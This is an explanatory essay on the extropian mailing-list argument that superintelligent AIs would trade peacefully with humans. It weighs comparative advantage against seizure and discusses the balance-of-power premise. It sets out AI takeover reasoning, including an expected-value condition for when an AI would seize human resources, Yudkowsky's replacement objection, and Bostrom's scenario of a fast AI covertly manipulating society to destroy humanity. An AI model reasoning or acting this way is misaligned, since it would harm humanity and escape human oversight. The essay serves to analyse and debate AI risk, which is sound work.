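# The balance of many comparable AIs in arguments that superintelligence would trade peacefully with humans

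## Who expected superhuman machines to trade with us

The peaceful-trade argument holds that machines far more intelligent than people would buy from them, sell to them, sign contracts and respect property, whatever the machines' goals, because exchange would serve them better than force. Futurists who called themselves extropians developed the idea between the late 1980s and the end of the 1990s, much of it on a single e-mail list. Most versions depend on the balance premise, the often unstated assumption that many such machines would exist, with similar power, and that together they would stop any one of them from using force.

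### The extropians and their list

Max More and Tom W. Bell, two students at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. More was a British philosopher who had changed his name from O'Connor, and Bell wrote as Tom Morrow. They printed 50 copies of the first issue, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew some of the group and wrote critically about it (Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*). They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, vitality and order.

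Extropianism was a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Its followers talked about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), uploading (moving a human mind into a computer), nanotechnology and AI. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met a group of them in an apartment in Culver City, California, and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

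The e-mail list mattered more than the magazine. More (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, dates the list to August 1991. According to the essay *The Politics of Transhumanism*, it drew thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met another extropian in person. A searchable archive, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, now holds about 256,000 messages from 20 years. The format affects how much weight the early texts can carry, because many are replies of a few paragraphs, some sent within hours of the message they answer, and their writers were not trying to set out every premise.

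Five writers from this circle matter most to the argument. The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied much of the group's picture of the machines in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which More put among the ten works a newcomer should read first. Goertzel quotes a 1993 conversation in which Moravec said that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

Robin Hanson spent nine years researching AI, Bayesian statistics and hypertext publishing at Lockheed and NASA, and by 1996 was writing to the list from the California Institute of Technology. He liked to apply economics to strange futures. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), written for *Extropy*, he argued that cheap copying of uploaded minds would push wages down while total wealth rose. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden and a prolific contributor.

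Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at the London School of Economics, was more worried than Hanson about what a superhuman machine could do. In early 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose aim, according to *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998), was to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the list's debates as a teenager. By 2000, as Goertzel describes it, he was designing a "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that could make itself smarter and smarter by rewriting its own code. This design started with a single program improving itself, which is very different from starting with a market of many machines.

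### Why they reached for markets and law

Most extropians were radical libertarians. Goertzel says that the vast majority wanted to abolish government entirely or almost entirely. The historians Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-politanism*, similarly say that some extropians would have kept a minimal state for policing and money, but most wanted private firms to take over even defence and police, with private contracts to secure property. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, listed among the magazine's topics how free markets and voluntary associations could take over the useful functions of government.

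The libertarian outlook was the common one in the mid-1990s, when Hanson and Sandberg were making the case for trade, but members disagreed about whether the movement required it. In an October 1997 exchange on the list, *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, one member insisted that the movement's founding principles had never made libertarianism a defining belief. Another wondered whether they did not at least require thinking that something broadly like it was good. Bostrom (2005) notes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that More himself later moved away from the libertarian element.

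This outlook made it easy to extend law to machines. Anarcho-capitalists (libertarians who want private firms to provide even law and defence) see law as an arrangement that any property owner has reasons to join, because it protects the owner's contracts and goods along with everyone else's, and the owner need not be human. People who think law has to come from a state would instead see a machine that can defy the state as outside the law.

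The second source was the theory of "spontaneous order", which arises when many independent agents adjust to one another without a planner. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, made this idea central. His main example was the free market, but he also included biological evolution, ecosystems, the workings of the brain, and "agoric" computing, in which a market allocates processor time and memory among programs. In a later message to the list, More (1996), in *RE: The Extropian Principles*, confirmed that he meant the idea to cover all of these and not only society. Extropians thus already had a way to think of computation as a market. More's reading list also mixed the two subjects, with Moravec's book on machine intelligence, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a defence of private law, among its first ten titles.

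More also believed that history was moving towards "a polycentric system of distributed power shared among autonomous agents". Two years later, in *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) favoured bargaining over battling and exchange over compulsion, and opposed dangerous concentrations of coercive power.

The extropian picture of a good society included a balance of power among many parties before anyone applied that picture to AI. Someone who expects power to spread out among people will naturally expect the same among machines. This doesn't make the expectation wrong, but it helps explain why people so often didn't argue for it. A political theory of why a monopoly of force would be bad doesn't show that superhuman machines wouldn't produce one.

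### The argument

The clearest early statement of this expectation is Sandberg (1996), *Re: Thinking about the future*, posted on 26 August. Sandberg suggested that humanity's machine successors would probably not out-compete humans, because they would live elsewhere. Earth's corrosive air and deep gravity well would make it a terrible place for a tiny, dry machine built for space, and materials would be easier to get in the asteroid belt. Such machines might evolve there and trade their products for interesting biological experiences from Earth.

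More was less relaxed. He expected a period when AIs and humans would share much of the same space, especially the computer networks that human life depends on, and thought that powerful AIs there could commit extortion on a massive scale. He therefore wanted researchers to attend to the values they built into the machines.

On the same day, Hanson replied that More was giving too much credit to values and too little to institutions (Hanson (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*). The United States is not usually at war with Mexico, he wrote, and this has little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. Tall people have not slaughtered short people, and affection is not the reason for that either. Instead, armies deter other nations, laws deter crime, and people need each other. He thought humans had little to fear from AIs that were free, owned property and had allies among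 different nations and corporations.

According to the argument, a superhuman machine needs materials, energy and services to pursue its aims, and some of these belong to others. It can buy them or seize them. Seizing them brings heavy losses wherever police, armies or other machines can punish the theft, and the machine also loses the future business of everyone who hears about it. A machine this productive can easily afford to pay. It therefore pays, keeps its contracts and leaves humans in possession of what they own, whether it is fond of humans, indifferent to them or would even prefer them gone.

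That last sentence separates the argument from the more familiar reassuring claim that intelligence brings kindness. Some list members did doubt that a superintelligence could ever settle on values that favoured destroying humanity, but Hanson's argument didn't depend on this doubt. Four days after the first message, he accepted that his view covered a somewhat malicious AI, which would hold back because harming humans was illegal. In the worst case, Hanson (1996) wrote, "we would hunt it down and kill it."

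A single brilliant and cruel mind would refute the claim that intelligence brings kindness, but the peaceful-trade argument allows for any number of such minds as long as something can punish them. Its great attraction is that it assumes nothing about the machines' goals, since nobody knew in 1996 how to give a machine good ones. But this also means that everything depends on circumstances outside the machine. If nothing can punish the machine, its only remaining reason to trade peacefully is whatever it still gains from willing partners.

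Peace with the machines would let humans keep their property, but it wouldn't guarantee them wages. Hanson warned in his first message that people did have something to fear from AIs that could do their jobs better and for less.

### Terms for the machines and the balance of power

A superintelligence is a machine mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Extropians wrote it as "SI" or ">AI". Bostrom (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, wrote that if a moderately superhuman machine in a laboratory misbehaved, its makers would switch it off, and that one running a banking system could cause great losses but hardly total destruction. But he thought transhumanists had in mind something more like a machine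 a million times faster than any human brain, with a correspondingly large memory.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. List members also called these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs, the terms that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used in a September 1998 debate on the list with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) illustrates a hard takeoff with a fictional android that works with its makers to redesign itself repeatedly until it nears superintelligence. He writes that in a soft takeoff, progress is incremental and the machines stay relatively stable.

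In 1998, Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard (that is, fast) takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", in which the new intelligence would be spread across many small systems. How fast machines improve is a separate question from how many become dominant, though the speed surely affects the number.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. For example, a state with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten to ruin its rivals without being able to rule them.

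Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton doesn't have to be one mind, since Bostrom allowed that it could form when all advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same basic values.

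In a multipolar world, several independent powers exist and none can dominate the rest. Today's world of rival nuclear states is a rough example. A world with one superintelligence is multipolar only if something else, such as an alliance of states, is strong enough to resist domination by it.

Most of these terms are newer than the argument. In a 2005 note, Bostrom wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002, and "decisive strategic advantage" became a standard term through his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hanson and Sandberg, writing in 1996, had no settled name for the condition they relied on, and they tended to mention it only in passing in their messages. For example, Hanson's AIs have allies among *different* nations and corporations, which implies several camps.

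In August 1999, Sandberg (1999) replied in *SI Comparative Advantage* to Julian Assange, later the founder of WikiLeaks, who had told the list that superintelligences would grind humanity up for spare atoms. Sandberg argued that it makes economic sense to keep even lesser creatures in the economy. He also rejected the "instant god" scenario, in which the first AI improves itself so quickly that it can decide everyone's future. He thought it much more likely that a rising machine would hire others to do part of the work, perhaps paying for a new user interface with an old "cognitive core", so many connected businesses would follow behind the leaders. Eating people would then be a poor strategy, he concluded, partly because of economic ties with the weak, but also because the leaders would have competitors and partners of nearly equal power.

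Those are two separate reasons, and only the first could still hold if one AI suddenly became overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson (1996) made the same distinction when Bostrom pressed him that September. He granted that people would be at the mercy of one malicious super-AI far ahead of everyone else, but did not expect any AI to get that far ahead. This raises the question of whether the argument still works if the machines are not roughly equal.

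## Why gains from trade do not by themselves prevent seizure

Sandberg's first reason for expecting peace is that keeping weaker creatures in the economy is profitable. This comes from the law of comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The theorem is correct, and people often cite it when someone predicts that superintelligent machines would have no use for humans. But it only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out what a strong party could gain by taking the weak party's property.

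### How both sides gain

A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to make it than another party would, which means its opportunity cost is lower. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who is better than an apprentice at every task but has the apprentice wind the bobbins, because winding yarn would take the master away from the loom.

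Suppose an AI and a human can each produce computing or food, and the AI wants some food, perhaps as raw material for a chemical process.

| | Computing per hour | Food per hour | Cost of one unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 units | 100 units | 10 units of computing |
| Human | 1 unit | 0.5 units | 2 units of computing |

The AI is 1,000 times better than the human at computing and 200 times better at growing food. But for each unit of food it grows, it gives up five times as much computing as the human does.

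Now suppose a unit of food trades for 5 units of computing. In ten hours the human grows 5 units of food and sells them for 25 units of computing, whereas ten hours of work on computing would have produced only 10. The AI gives up 25 units of computing for the food, instead of the 50 it would have given up to grow the food itself. The human is 15 units of computing better off, and the AI 25. Any price between 2 and 10 would benefit both, though a price near 2 would give the AI almost all of the gain.

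The gain comes entirely from the difference between the two opportunity costs. If the AI improved its farming until it could grow 500 units of food an hour, its opportunity cost of food would fall to 2 units of computing, the same as the human's. Neither would then gain from trading, so the human would lose a trading partner even though the AI had become richer.

The AI's gain of 25 units of computing is also tiny by its own standards, since it can make that much in 90 seconds. If ordering, checking and collecting the food takes longer than that, the trade isn't worth making, even for an AI that would never steal.

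### What the theorem takes for granted

The example counts hours of work but leaves out the field where the human grows the food, along with the water, sunlight and electricity. It also assumes that each side keeps what it owns and carries on alone if they don't trade.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this assumption explicit using Ricardo's example. Without trade, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Each country will specialise only if that leaves it no worse off than working alone, which assumes that each is free to refuse. The essay then imagines a model in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator should still use comparative advantage to divide the work efficiently between the two countries. But whether the Portuguese benefit now depends on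 what the dictator wants, because they would die if they refused to cooperate, whereas before they could have supported themselves.

Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage applies just as well to a slave owner assigning tasks on a plantation as to two free countries deciding what to export. The peaceful outcome comes from property rights, which are an assumption of Ricardo's model.

Suppose next that the land and energy the human uses in a ten-hour day could instead run a second machine like the AI for six minutes. That machine would produce 100 units of computing, four times what the AI gains from a day's trade. The AI would gain more from trading than from taking the human's resources only if those resources would run the machine for less than 90 seconds a day.

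In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) rejects the argument that a superintelligence with the rest of the solar system would leave Earth its sunlight because it would hardly miss it. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. This is the same proportion as 77 dollars out of the 170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault owned, and Arnault doesn't give 77 dollars to everyone who would like it. To buy the sunlight, humans would have to use it to produce more of what the superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce with it. Yudkowsky thought it would be rather odd if they could.

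The comparison is between what the resources are worth in the AI's own hands and what it gets by leaving them with humans. How rich the AI already is doesn't affect this. One commenter on the horses essay guessed that a superintelligence's solar panels might get three times as much electricity from the same light as present ones, and that its indoor farms might grow more than ten times the crops. These are only guesses, but what humans offer in return would have to make up for a gap of that sort.

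Yudkowsky also gave the historical example of Europeans reaching the Americas. They could gain from trading with the people who lived there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more than their land. The horses essay objects that this isn't a failure of Ricardo's law, which correctly implies that peaceful trade would have made Europeans richer. Taking the land could make them richer still. I think the objection is right about the economics, and it makes the case more worrying, since the gains from trade were real and did not protect the people who lived there.

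### When taking pays better than buying

A would-be thief also has to consider that the attempt may fail. An AI that cares only about its expected resources will try seizure when

*pS* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > *T*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *S* the value of what it would seize, *L* the loss it would suffer on failure, *C* the cost of making the attempt, and *T* the value of continuing to trade. All the values must cover the same period. *S* is the value of the spoils in their best use, which might mean forcing the former owners to work or removing them.

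Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success at which an attempt is worthwhile:

*p* > (*T* + *L* + *C*) / (*S* + *L*)

In the example, trade over 1,000 days is worth 25,000 units of computing to the AI, and the human's land and energy would be worth 100,000. Suppose that an attempt at seizure uses 5,000 units, and that if it fails, the authorities switch the AI off for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and it loses a million units. The AI will then attempt seizure only if it has at least a 94% chance of success.

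If the trade were worth nothing, the threshold would drop only to 91%. Without the punishment, it would drop to 30%. In this example, nearly all of the human's safety comes from the threat of being switched off rather than the food.

Trade could matter more with other numbers. If most of the value lay in skills that humans would use only willingly, *S* would be small and *T* large, and an AI might have good reason to leave humans alone even if it was sure to win. An early AI that depends on people to run its power stations and build its chips could be in that position. But comparative advantage guarantees only that *T* is greater than zero, and only if the gain from trade exceeds the resources spent dealing with humans.

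Formal work on AI goals reached the same result. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled the claim that nearly any advanced AI would have reasons to acquire resources. They say that agents in their model trade and cooperate only while this brings more than force would, and that these agents do not leave humans alone unless their goals place intrinsic value on the regions where humans live. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, likewise starts from a model in which theft brings more than trade if it goes unpunished, and only sanctions deter it.

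The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a more extreme example of the temptation to seize. In its example, a human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human gets two hamburgers for the energy needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, as Ricardo would predict. But if the AI took the human's 10,000 joules instead of trading, it could make 500 videos.

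The post then supposes that the human can make a hundred videos a day and that the universe lasts for only that day. The human's energy for those videos is a million joules, enough for the AI to make 50,000 videos. According to the post, the AI would therefore try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, which gives it an expected gain of one video.

This leaves out the trade the AI gives up by attacking. A day's trade saves it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, so the break-even chance is one in a thousand, assuming an attempt costs nothing and failure brings no punishment. The post also says that the AI would accept ever more ridiculous odds as the history of the universe lengthens. But a longer history multiplies the value of the trade and the value of the energy equally, so their ratio stays the same. Greater efficiency would lower the break-even chance, to one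 in two thousand if the AI needed half as much energy for each good and the rate of exchange didn't change.

One in a thousand is still a very low threshold, and the post is right that comparative advantage adds almost no security for people who have no other protection.

### The argument on the list in August 1999

Most of these points had already come up, scattered across the extropians' mailing list, within about ten days. Assange based his claim about spare atoms on the thought that superintelligences with a drive to control the materials they run on would multiply, and that "others will become food". On this view, it doesn't help much if most of the machines are content to trade, because those that seize materials will outgrow them.

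Sandberg answered by asking about the law of comparative advantage. Brent Allsop, who also disagreed with Assange, asked what this law was and whether it supported his side.

Robert J. Bradbury's *SI Comparative Advantage* (1999) described comparative advantage as being in a better economic position than someone with a different location or different knowledge, which is closer to absolute advantage. His example was shoe manufacturing moving from the United States to Asia for cheap labour. He then listed what might give one star-sized superintelligence an edge over another, such as the size of its star, its distance from the radiation near the galactic centre and its place in a galactic communication network. He expected such beings to negotiate contracts over fuel, but his scheme did not include humans.

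Another subscriber, J. R. Molloy, correctly explained on the same day that even a country that is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in whatever it is least bad at. Daniel Ust (1999), in *Re: Free Will*, quoted Molloy's explanation and added the economist Ludwig von Mises's example of a lawyer who types twice as fast as her secretary. She can earn 200 dollars an hour practising law, while typing is worth only 12, so she does better to pay the secretary to type.

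Ust also reported an objection from a socialist acquaintance, that nobody had proved the law for more than two parties. He replied that a market consists of trades between pairs. That is a fair defence of the claim that both sides gain from trade, but additional parties change how much a trader would lose if a particular partner were gone. If another AI will sell food at almost the same price as the human, the buyer loses almost nothing by losing the human. The presence of many AIs might therefore make humans safer by making theft riskier, but also make humans less valuable as suppliers.

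On 25 August 1999, in *Re: SI Comparative Advantage*, a subscriber who signed as Chris (hibbert@netcom.com) corrected Bradbury. He wrote that the surprising part of the theorem is that everyone gains even if one firm or country is ahead in every market, as long as the weaker producers work where their disadvantage is smallest. He thought the implications for the debate about superintelligence should be obvious.

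In the next paragraph he began to doubt them. His analysis was static, and he suspected that over the long term competition might remove the worst producers from the population, especially if their weakness was an inherited trait "like being biological". Each producer should still look for its comparative advantage at any given moment. But humans could gain from trade at every moment while their numbers steadily declined.

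Bradbury accepted the correction but raised the problem of delay. People pay perhaps ten dollars to get a parcel a day sooner, but a superintelligence waiting for goods from another star would lose years of enormous computing power. Only extremely rare information would be worth buying over such distances, unless the seller could offer it cheaply to a hundred billion customers.

Yudkowsky replied to Chris that "chimpanzees, much less rocks, are not famous for migrating to janitorial jobs". He added that the result fails if the worst producers use up resources that the best producers could use better.

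Bradbury answered that comparative advantage requires both parties to be able to do the job. This answers the rock example, but I don't think it fully answers the chimpanzee example. A chimpanzee can push a mop, but nobody hires one, because training it, supervising it and repairing the damage would cost far more than the mopping is worth. The AI in the example above would likewise lose from trading if it spent more than 90 seconds a day managing its human supplier. A commenter on the horses essay made the same point with a toddler who offers to cook dinner from 77 dollars' worth of ingredients. Most people would refuse even though the toddler's time is free, because they would still have to pay for the ingredients.

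Another commenter in that discussion disputed this step, arguing that it depends on how valuable the superintelligence's alternatives are, and that nobody yet knows what they will be. If its time were valuable enough, even clumsy help could be worth having. That is possible, but the more valuable its other projects are, the more it would also gain from using the human's materials for them.

A comparative advantage in something that hardly anyone wants is worth very little. Bradbury used an example to make this point against the optimists. He supposed that somebody in the world must have a large comparative advantage in making flint spearheads, yet that person had no company listed on the stock market alongside Amazon.

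### Replacing the trading partner

Lee Daniel Crocker gave the most careful defence of trade in the thread. He argued that humans threaten very few of a superintelligence's resources, only the atoms in their bodies and the energy that keeps them alive. Humans could therefore "earn our keep" without being good at anything, as long as they produced something the superintelligence valued slightly more than those atoms. It could be something the superintelligence could also make itself, and art or merely entertaining behaviour might be enough.

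Crocker saw that comparative advantage alone would not prevent seizure, so he compared what humans produce with what they consume. In terms of the seizure condition, he argued that *S* might be so small that even a modest *T* would exceed it.

Yudkowsky replied that the atoms should instead be valued by the best use the superintelligence could make of them. If it keeps humans because they are entertaining, it could surely build something more entertaining from the same matter. He claimed that even he could design such lifeforms, and suggested Buffy the Vampire Slayer as a replacement for humanity.

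Gains from trade do not protect humans if an AI could replace them with better trading partners. Whatever the AI wants from humans, such as food or research, some arrangement of their matter and energy would supply the most of it. Humans are safe on purely commercial grounds only if they are that arrangement, or so close to it that replacing them would take more resources than the improvement is worth. Evolution did not shape humans to be ideal suppliers to a superintelligence. For an AI that can build its own workers, the value of seizure therefore includes the value of all future trade with those workers.

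The objection doesn't apply to an AI that wants something only the original humans can provide. Yudkowsky himself mentioned one such case, in which a superintelligence might keep humans to encourage other civilisations to develop their own superintelligences. He thought this more likely than humans being kept as entertainers, but still not likely. The superintelligence would then be protecting humans because of a particular goal, whereas the peaceful-trade argument is supposed to work whatever the AI's goals are.

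The standard academic statement of the replacement objection is in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for handling artificial general intelligence (AI at or above the human level in most domains). Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that the appeal to gains from trade assumes the AIs lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans, replace them with a better trading partner, and trade with that partner instead. They noted that humans already do something similar when they clear a forest, and the species in it, to build houses.

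They also borrowed an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. Comparative advantage guarantees that such a wage exists, but not that anyone can live on it. Yudkowsky makes the same criticism in his 2024 essay, where he says the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist.

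Horses are an imperfect comparison, since they never owned anything and could not refuse to work. They also did not disappear. A commenter on the horses essay put the American horse population at about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million at its lowest in 1959 and 6.65 million in recent years, and suggested that people kept horses because they had come to enjoy riding. That recovery depended on human affection for horses, and the peaceful-trade argument was meant not to rely on that kind of help.

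The objection still comes up in debates about jobs. A reader commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AIs are perfect substitutes for people and cost less to run, human comparative advantage will exist only in theory, because it would make more sense to remove the humans and spend their upkeep on more AI labour. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* asks the narrower question of how people without capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. Showing that wages will stay high would be a reassuring answer to that question, but it would not show that anyone would respect the workers' property.

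The AI could also get most of what force would bring without using force. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a much smarter party could sell people addictive substances or talk them into a series of bad trades, each of which respected their property rights, until they had almost nothing left. This might be far less risky and take far fewer resources than an attack, especially where the law punishes theft but allows bad trades.

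### Conquest is costly and risky

Defenders of peaceful trade have a good reply to most of this. Strong countries do not routinely invade weak ones, even those with valuable land, because conquest is expensive and often fails. Hanson's example of the United States and Mexico relied on the same observation.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* responds to the comparison with countries by pointing out that very few nations are better than their neighbours at everything, and none by the margins in the cat-video example. An invader also has to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure that make up much of a nation's value. War damages the attacker too. Governments are averse to risk and think only a few years ahead, and even if invading Britain were in America's interest, anyone who wanted to do it would have great difficulty persuading American elites and the public.

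Each of these points is about a part of the seizure condition other than *T*. Damage to cities and unwilling workers reduce *S*. The expense of the war is *C*, resistance lowers *p*, and retaliation raises *L*. Public opinion constrains the attacking country from within, and an AI might not have that constraint. All of these would discourage an invasion even if the two countries had never traded.

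Bradbury's reply to Yudkowsky made the same kind of argument. He granted that the worst producers might be using their materials extraordinarily badly. But he wrote that their neighbours would still leave them alone if fetching a tenth of those materials took a thousand years and used up a hundred years of a star's output. A conqueror could instead set up production on the spot, but by the time it finished, everyone else in the galaxy might have learned to make the same product at home. Distance thus raises *C* and lowers *S*. But Bradbury also concluded that distance and shrinking markets would leave little reason to trade with the weak producers, making comparative advantage a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. Humans who share a planet with the AI would mostly lack the protection of distance.

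Risk aversion might also hold back an uncertain AI. Carl Shulman, in a 2011 conference abstract, argued that AIs with many different goals would be risk-averse about resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. For example, an AI whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources would rather keep a guaranteed 100 units than take an even chance of 300 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 150. Such an AI would need better odds than the formula above implies. Shulman concluded that it would accept credible offers of cooperation unless it was very likely to win.

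This helps the defenders and doesn't require the AI to be kind, but it depends on how likely the AI is to lose and how much it would lose. As *p*, the chance that seizure succeeds, approaches one, the term (1 − *p*)*L* shrinks towards zero however severe the punishment, and a cautious AI has almost as little to fear as a reckless one. Keeping *p* low requires an opponent that can fight back, and a human who can only offer cheap food is not enough. Sandberg's other reason, the expectation that the leading machines would have competitors of nearly equal power, was meant to supply such an opponent.

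## How machines of similar power were meant to enforce the peace

In August 1996, Hanson argued that people had little to fear from free, property-owning AIs. He was counting on human laws and armies to deter any machine that turned to force. Eight days later, after Bostrom had described a machine that no human police could catch, Hanson said that other AIs would do the policing instead. He first made the balance premise explicit in that reply, where he gave it a single sentence.

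### From human police to machine police

The exchange began with More's worry about extortion through computer networks. On 26 August, More reasoned that superintelligence might well arrive before really good robotics. If the machines needed humans for physical work, humans would still be in a strong position, but the machines would already be inside the networks.

The institutions that Hanson thought mattered more than values, from armies to criminal law, were ones that humans ran.

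The next day Bostrom asked whether Hanson meant that human values are fairly constant, or that society shapes them, so that the framework around powerful agents mostly determines how they behave. If that was true today, Bostrom wrote, they could then ask whether superhuman AI would make it less true.

Hanson replied that legal and military deterrence prevent violence in many situations, whatever the values of the agents involved. This is a stronger claim because it doesn't require institutions to improve anybody's character. But he did not address Bostrom's follow-up question of whether deterrence would still work in a world with superhuman machines.

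On 30 August Bostrom restated Hanson's position as the claim that the police would come for a malicious AI, and added that he feared he had misunderstood again. Hanson confirmed that Bostrom had understood him. If the threat of hunting down the machine was not enough, Hanson wrote, "we might hunt down and kill all its kin". He called this an ancient idea.

Hanson didn't explain what an AI's kin would be. If they are its copies, or other programs that share its code, the threat would deter a machine that cared what happened to them. It might also give the copies a reason to stop the offender themselves. But in his messages up to this point, Hanson still says that "we" would do the hunting.

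Bostrom challenged that assumption on 3 September. He imagined a machine a million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, it could have done 67 years of human thinking in the 35 minutes Hanson took to reply on 30 August. It would not need to fight the police, because it could steer society through subtle suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing perfectly decent.

Bostrom thought that how much the machine could achieve this way depended on how much sociology and psychology remained to be discovered and how close the world already was to a disaster. The machine would exploit regularities that human observers took for coincidence. A medical experiment might produce a deadly virus as a by-product, for example, or a small incident might set off escalating hatred between China and the United States. He concluded that if the world contained only one full-blown superhuman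 AI, and it was malicious, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

Hanson replied the same afternoon. He granted the point about a single machine but said that similar fears arise whenever one person controls a vastly superior technology, such as nanotechnology, nuclear weapons or "homemade black holes". Realistically, he wrote, "any one AI probably won't be too far ahead of any other AI", so they could "police each other".

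AI police are a better answer to Bostrom than human police would have been. An AI of similar speed and knowledge might recognise a campaign of manipulation that people would miss, and could respond before it was over. But an AI that polices other AIs may lack the obvious reason human police have to protect humans. Hanson also gave no reason to expect the machines to remain similar in power. The next day Bostrom disputed both parts of the answer, arguing that a breakthrough could put one AI out of the others' reach and that later AIs might inherit the first one's values.

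Not everyone who expected peace relied on rival machines. In *Thinking about the future*, a message to the same thread on 3 September, Eric Watt Forste (1996) accepted that a superintelligence could destroy civilisation if that were its main project. But he doubted that such a project would survive competition from the machine's other projects, most of which would go better with human cooperation. He argued that in people, bloodlust usually gives way to the desire for things like money and sex, and that violence is a poor way to get these in a modern society.

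About an hour earlier, Forste had borrowed a related argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that much of the useful information about local resources is in people's heads. Forste thought market prices were almost the only way to draw on it. A superintelligence could spend time building a vast network of sensors and motors, or it could use the five billion humans who already had their own. Forste suggested that anyone worried about superintelligence should look for flaws in Hayek's arguments before building a superintelligence.

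Forste argued that *T*, the value of continued trade in the seizure condition, would be very large. That could protect humans from even a single dominant machine, but only while it had no better way to get the information and labour they provided. Yudkowsky's objection that a superintelligence could build better trading partners therefore applies fully to Forste's argument. Hanson's police do not depend on humans being useful, so his version is stronger as long as there are several machines.

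### Moravec's rules for robot companies

Moravec had worked on the same problem three years earlier, and he did not expect a balance to last on its own. In his essay *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he described a world around 2050 in which fully automated companies do all the productive work and their taxes support a retired humanity. The companies can own property and make contracts, as corporations do now, but they have no right to life and no vote.

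Humans control these companies mainly by writing the law into their motives. Moravec suggested an elaborate version of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights included. A company with the right motives would not want to cheat and would be "happy to die" to stay within the law.

He thought this would sometimes fail. An accident, an unforeseen interaction or human malice could produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals, so he added two more kinds of rule. "Police" clauses would require the lawful companies to act together against an outlaw, by refusing it services or even using force. Antitrust provisions would limit collusion and require overgrown companies to divide into competing ones, "ensuring diversity and multiplicity".

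The police clauses could not work without the antitrust provisions. If one company had most of the world's robots, the others could refuse to deal with it but could not suppress it. If most of the companies colluded, too few would be left to act as police. Moravec thus relied on the law to keep power similar, whereas Hanson predicted that it would be.

Moravec also wanted to limit how powerful any person on Earth could become, because he considered freely growing superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth". Anyone who wished to grow beyond broad human bounds, for example by moving into a robot body, would have to give up the legal standing of a human, including the vote, the subsidised income, the protection of the corporate police and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to settle in space.

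The scheme's weakness is that the antitrust clause is part of the software of the company it restrains. A company that malfunctions badly enough to turn rogue may also stop obeying the instruction to split up, and it might already be too big for the others to handle.

The science fiction writer Charles Platt raised a similar objection in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired. He said Moravec was adding a second set of rules to solve a problem that robots had created by breaking the first set, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, in a passage included in Elon University's database of predictions. He said that everything would depend on how people created it, and that building the machines and the laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

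Even if companies obeyed the rules, they could still manipulate people in the way that worried Bostrom. Moravec expected law-abiding companies to build ever more accurate models of their customers and to steer them with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as superintelligences just doing their job, so the police clauses would not apply to it.

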